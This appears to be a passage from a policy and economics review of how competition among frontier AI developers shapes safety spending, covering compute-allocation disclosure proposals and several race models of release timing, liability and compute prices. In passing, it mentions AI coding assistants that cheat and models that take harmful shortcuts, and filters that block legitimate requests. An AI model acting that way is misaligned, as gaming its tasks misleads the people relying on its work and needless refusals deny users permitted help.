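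A filter that stops a model from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore have a different label in each system. Accountants treat it as part of the cost of computing. Statisticians don't count running it as research, although designing it may have been. Under the AI Act, it reduces a systemic risk. Economists still see it mainly as harm abatement. These labels don't contradict one another, because accountants want to measure a company's profit, statisticians want to measure research, and lawmakers want to make someone responsible for preventing harm. None of those three groups is trying to predict how a merger would change the developer's spending. A law can also change the economic category, for example by making the developer liable for outsiders' losses.

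### What better disclosures would include

Dean and Larsen propose that companies report how they use their computing power. Each company would record what every job was for, who ran it and which chips it used. It would then work out how much computing power went to serving customers, misuse filters, capability research and other research, and how much sat idle. The company could publish the results every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry real penalties, ideally in companies' financial disclosures.

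Dean and Larsen's purpose is to verify that companies are slowing down, so they count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which a project that mainly made a model safer but also made it somewhat more capable might count as safety. A company could report work that does both as a separate category, so that readers could apply either rule.

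It would also help to know where extra computing power for safety came from, since two developers could report the same increase after giving up quite different things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that can take the computing power from customers or from capability research. In its analysis, only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but deprives customers of later improvements.

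Computing power would still be only part of the record. An analyst who wanted to sort safety spending by its economic function would also need:

- staff time spent on safety, including people who moved temporarily from other teams
- the length of each delay, the reason for it and the work done in the meantime
- the purpose of each large project, and whether the developer, its customers or outsiders would have suffered the loss it was meant to prevent
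- the share of research spending that led to published methods, code or tests
- evidence of what customers pay for safeguards, such as the price difference between two versions of a model

Companies might reasonably keep some of this secret, including how their filters work and anything that could help a plaintiff. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 research projects, chosen at random from those the company did not count as capability work, so that outsiders could judge whether those projects were labeled correctly. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measures like its 6 percent figure.

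Such checks matter because publishing a number gives a developer a reason to improve it. A developer that relabelled 5 of its 94 units of capability research as safety would raise its safety share from 6 to 11 percent without changing anyone's work. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without deliberate deception. They think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could exceed the 4 percent that their hypothetical company devotes to research outside capabilities.

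## What economic models of AI competition assume about safety

Even a complete record of developers' safety spending would not show what they would spend after a breakup. With no breakup to study, economists build models in which AI companies choose between safety and something else they want, and work out how competition changes the choice. These models can test the second premise, that each category of spending responds to market structure in a characteristic way. If the premise were right, models that put safety in the same category should predict the same effect of competition, but several of them predict different effects.

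### Releasing early or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) treat an AI model's safety as fixed but initially unknown. Two firms each have a finished model that they can't make safer, so they choose only when to release it. A firm that releases in the first of two periods learns at once whether its model is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the model. A firm that waits can test its model privately. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one.

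Competition matters because the firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market later. Its users' data improve the model, and customers find it hard to switch.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe one earns 100 per period for a firm with the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 112 in liability. Releasing early then loses 6 on average (50 minus 56), so if tests are perfect, two firms that coordinated would both wait for the results. But suppose there is also a 40 percent chance that both models are safe and the firms compete, in which case the first to release keeps 70 percent of the market instead of 50. The head start is then worth 8 on average, more than the loss of 6, so both firms release early. Each expects to earn 27, but would have expected 30 if both had waited.

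The race depends partly on how similar the models are. If their risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall to 25 percent and the head start would be worth only 5. Neither firm would then release its model alone. But if one firm expected the other to release, it would do better to release too and bear 3, its half of the early loss, than to fall behind. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out.

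Competition can also make firms wait longer than is best for them. In another example, the two firms' models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent, liability is 100, tests detect 80 percent of unsafe models, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. The table shows what one firm expects to earn.

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
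|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 10 | 4 |
| Firm waits | 16 | 9.2 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because the rival's release would reveal whether the firm's own model was safe before the firm had to release it. Both firms therefore wait, although they would earn slightly more if both released early. This is the same free-riding that discourages research when rivals can benefit from each other's discoveries. However, Choi and colleagues find that society is best off when neither firm releases early, provided an unsafe model would do enough harm and the two periods matter equally.

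They also calculate how much of the harm a firm should pay for. If customers gain as much from a safe model as the firm does, the right share is half, because a firm that collected half of the benefit and paid for all of the harm would be too cautious. The right liability would make waiting in the two firms' joint interest when it is best for society, but it would not stop either firm from trying to get ahead of the other.

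*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also studies timing, but its firms decide when to stop developing AI. The danger comes from development rather than use, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a monopolist's profits by 1 percent, but those of a firm with a close rival by 3 percent, because that firm would also win some of its rival's customers. If the month carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the monopolist stops and the firm with a rival continues.

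Two rivals therefore push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. How much further they go depends on how quickly each notices that the other has stopped. If they notice immediately, both stop at or before a definite point. If they notice slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm gains little by stopping if its rival won't soon notice and follow. Better monitoring of rivals could therefore reduce the risk without changing the number of firms.

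Neither model covers the case in which a rival's mistake is fatal to everyone, so no one can learn from it. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the United States and China as racing under this danger. In the model, a catastrophe hits both countries whichever of them causes it, so the prospect of a worse one doesn't make either country wait longer. Ordinary investment theory, by contrast, predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait.

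### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a University of Chicago model in which firms share a fixed pool of resources, so a firm gives up safety to go faster. As more firms enter, they shift towards speed and away from safety, and artificial general intelligence arrives sooner but with a higher risk of catastrophe.

Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The effect on risk reverses at a critical market size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from the technology, while above it they race even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that in markets with few firms, extra resources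 can let developers spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

A government that broke up a developer and gave the new companies cheap computing power could therefore make matters worse in two ways if the breakup took the market past the cutoff. But the effect of adding a firm depends on its motives as well as on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer could improve outcomes in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris reports that it would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

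The result also depends on how dangers add up. Gan first assumes that each developer accounts for an equal share of a fixed industry hazard. As rivals enter, each developer ignores a larger part of the danger, so the share of computing power used to make models more capable rises or stays the same. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, that share of computing power can fall as more firms enter. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five developers, because more developers are taking risks.

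### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety (Xₛ) and performance (Xₚ). Performance is

p = B × Xₚ^β,

and the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β determine how quickly computing power improves safety and performance, while A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponent θ determines how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier to achieve.

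In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case each developer loses d. If q is a developer's chance of winning, avoiding a disaster is worth q + d to it. With d at 0.5, this is worth 1 to each of two equal developers, but only 0.7 to each of five. This resembles the franchise-value argument from banking, since more rivals leave each developer with less to lose. However, Jensen and colleagues don't test the effect of adding developers.

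Their main result is that when computing power becomes cheaper for everyone, identical developers become safer if θ is less than α/β and less safe if θ is greater. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. When the price falls, each buys four times as much computing power and splits it between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ.

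| θ | New odds for each developer | Chance that each avoids a disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36 to 1 | 97% | 95% |
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 67% |

Real developers might also change how they divide their computing power. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by using a computer to find choices that no developer would want to change, given what the others do. They checked their claims for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

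In the model, a large enough discount for a single developer, such as one a cloud company might give a partner, brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford both a lead and a high level of safety. But a smaller discount can increase the risk. So if a separation rule ended a developer's cheap access to its parent's data centres, the effect on safety could depend on how large the discount had been.

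### Safety that earns revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat safety as a possible source of revenue. A developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals, then improves both, sells the product and shares the revenue with the developer. In this economic model, a weak safety law aimed at the specialist can make the product less safe.

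A simplified example that leaves out performance shows how. The developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Each point of safety adds 10 to that revenue, and adding z points costs a company z². Without a law, each company adds 2.5 points, for a total of 5, and makes a profit of 18.75.

Now a law requires the finished product to have at least 4 points of safety, one fewer than it already has. The developer can then stop working on safety altogether, because the specialist must reach 4 points even without help. The developer's profit rises to 20, the specialist's falls to 4, and the product's safety drops from 5 points to 4.

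A law that covered both companies could do better. If it required 3 points from the developer and 6 from the finished product, each company would add 3 points and make a profit of 21. Each would benefit from knowing that the other could not leave all the work to it. Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules for specialists backfire in a broad class of cases, but rules for the developer alone do not.

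The model has only one developer, so it can't be used to predict what happens when developers compete. It does suggest that splitting a company's model business from its applications business could reduce safety. In the example, a single company doing both would keep all the revenue from each point of safety and would add 10 points instead of 5. Jayapal's framework would instead separate infrastructure from AI systems, but the same problem could arise if the cloud business did part of the safety work, such as protecting model weights.

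### The same category, different predictions

The table compares these models with Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and competing travel agencies.

| Model | Role of safety | Nearest category | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | An unknown property that use or testing reveals | Risk control, with spillovers of information | Earlier release if being first pays, delay if firms can learn from rivals |
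| Fudenberg and Koh | A decision to stop development | Risk control | Development goes at least as far as under monopoly |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources not spent on speed | Risk control, for a danger that rivals also create | More speed and more risk |
| Jensen and colleagues | Computing power not spent on performance | Risk control, for a danger that rivals also create | Not tested, but a large enough advantage for one developer lowers risk |
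| Laufer and colleagues | An attribute that raises revenue | Product quality | Not tested, since there is one developer |
| Tsoy | A way to reduce the cost of accidents | Product quality | More safety than would maximise industry profit, but sometimes less per chatbot as agencies multiply |

Four of the models are closest to prudential risk control, because the firms in them take care to avoid their own losses. A regulator who knew only this could not predict whether competition would lead to earlier or later releases. Even within Choi and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the quality of tests, the similarity of the two firms' products and the advantage of being first.

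Like Tsoy, Choi and colleagues compare rival firms with firms that act jointly. Neither varies the number of firms, so their results may not apply if two of five developers merge.

### Changing only the role of safety

The Chicago result could reverse if safety helped a firm win. A hypothetical race, much simpler than the Chicago model, shows when this would happen. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If a firm wins, its system has a probability x of causing a catastrophe, in which case the firm earns nothing. Otherwise it earns a prize proportional to x, because investing more in speed gives it a more capable system to sell. A monopolist maximises x(1 − x), so it puts 50 percent of its resources into speed.

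When a firm has rivals, its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all firms' scores. In a pure speed race, the score is x. If buyers choose the winner and can see how safe each system is, the score might instead be x(1 − x)². For n identical firms, let m = (n − 1)/n. No firm wants to change its share x when it equals (1 + m)/(2 + m) in the speed race, or (1 + m)/(2 + 3m) when buyers reward safety. The risk of catastrophe equals this share.

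| Number of firms | Risk if only speed wins | Risk if buyers also reward safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 43% |
| 5 | 64% | 41% |

Both columns describe races with the same firms, resources and technology. Competition makes firms care more about whatever wins the race, so it raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other.

Competition can increase risk even when buyers care a little about safety. If they gave it less weight, with a score of x√(1 − x), two firms would run a risk of about 55 percent, still higher than the monopolist's 50 percent. The effect changes direction when the score is x(1 − x), which the monopolist already maximises. In this example, competition therefore improves safety only if buyers give safety more weight, compared with speed, than a monopolist would in its own interest. Buyers who can't observe safety give it no weight.

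In Choi and colleagues' model, rewarding safety could make the race worse. They note that the first mover's larger market share can be seen as a premium for safety, since its model has survived a period of real use. A firm can earn that premium only by releasing early. But if buyers trusted test results more than a record of use, a firm that waited and passed its tests might take most of the market. In the earlier example, if the early firm kept only 40 percent of the market instead of 70, its head start would bring a loss of 4 instead of a gain of 8, and both firms would wait.

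Jensen and colleagues' result reverses at θ = α/β, which is 1 in the example with two developers. Cheaper computing power can therefore make developers safer even when safety still burdens performance, for instance when θ is 0.5. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak law might no longer backfire if safety brought in no revenue. If safety also did nothing to make performance cheaper, neither company would invest in it voluntarily, so the law would have no voluntary investment to reduce.

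### Customers, budgets and other omissions

In most of these models, safety reduces speed or performance. That fits a delayed release or a filter that blocks legitimate requests, but not a programming assistant that cheats less. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a product few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe. They also cite a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers in which helpful and harmless models improved at similar rates as they got larger.

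A single value of θ probably can't describe all safety work. Ren and colleagues found that more capable AI models scored higher on some safety benchmarks and lower on others. Cheaper computing power might therefore make a developer's AI models more accurate but more likely to take harmful shortcuts. An economic model with one number for safety would have to combine these changes, and the result would depend on the weight given to each.

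Some race models also leave out customers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the winner takes the whole prize, while real developers can sell to different customers at the same time. Choi and colleagues have two firms split a market, but their main analysis leaves out price competition and differences between products. Neither model can represent a developer winning cautious customers, such as hospitals, while a rival attracts people who dislike refusals.

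Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model can't leave the race or run out of money, so fear of bankruptcy never leads them to skip tests. They also can't copy one another's safety methods. In Choi and colleagues' paper, a firm can learn from a rival's release whether its own AI model is likely to be safe, but not how to make it safer. Firms in the paper can't invest in safety, so Choi and colleagues name such investment as an important subject for future research.

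Real developers also differ in how seriously they take the danger. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to give cheap computing power to the more worried developer than to its rival, if the two disagree enough. If they disagree only a little, helping the more worried one can be the worse choice, partly because its rival may cut corners to keep up.

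### What is known about real AI developers

Evidence from real companies could show which assumptions are most accurate, but very little exists. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, found that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. No empirical study of how competition affects AI developers' safety spending appears to have come out since. Competition authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have written reports on the market for foundation models, but Choi and colleagues say none systematically examines how competition and safety affect each other.

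Such a study would be difficult because there are few leading developers and they publish little about what they spend. The number of competitors has also changed at the same time as AI models, the law and the companies' revenues, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of one for that of another.

AI executives' public statements are consistent with competitive pressure. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives have reasons to make such statements whether or not they are true, since they shift blame for the speed of their own companies onto others.

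Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, had less reason to protect the company. In a resignation letter that Choi and colleagues quote, he wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't attribute the pressure to competitors in the quoted passage, and he described similar pressures in society generally.

Researchers could learn more from the time developers spend on testing. If a developer recorded when it finished training and released each model, a researcher could check whether the gap shrank after a rival released a better model. The developer would also have to report how much testing it did in that time, because AI agents may now do in a day what used to take its staff a week.
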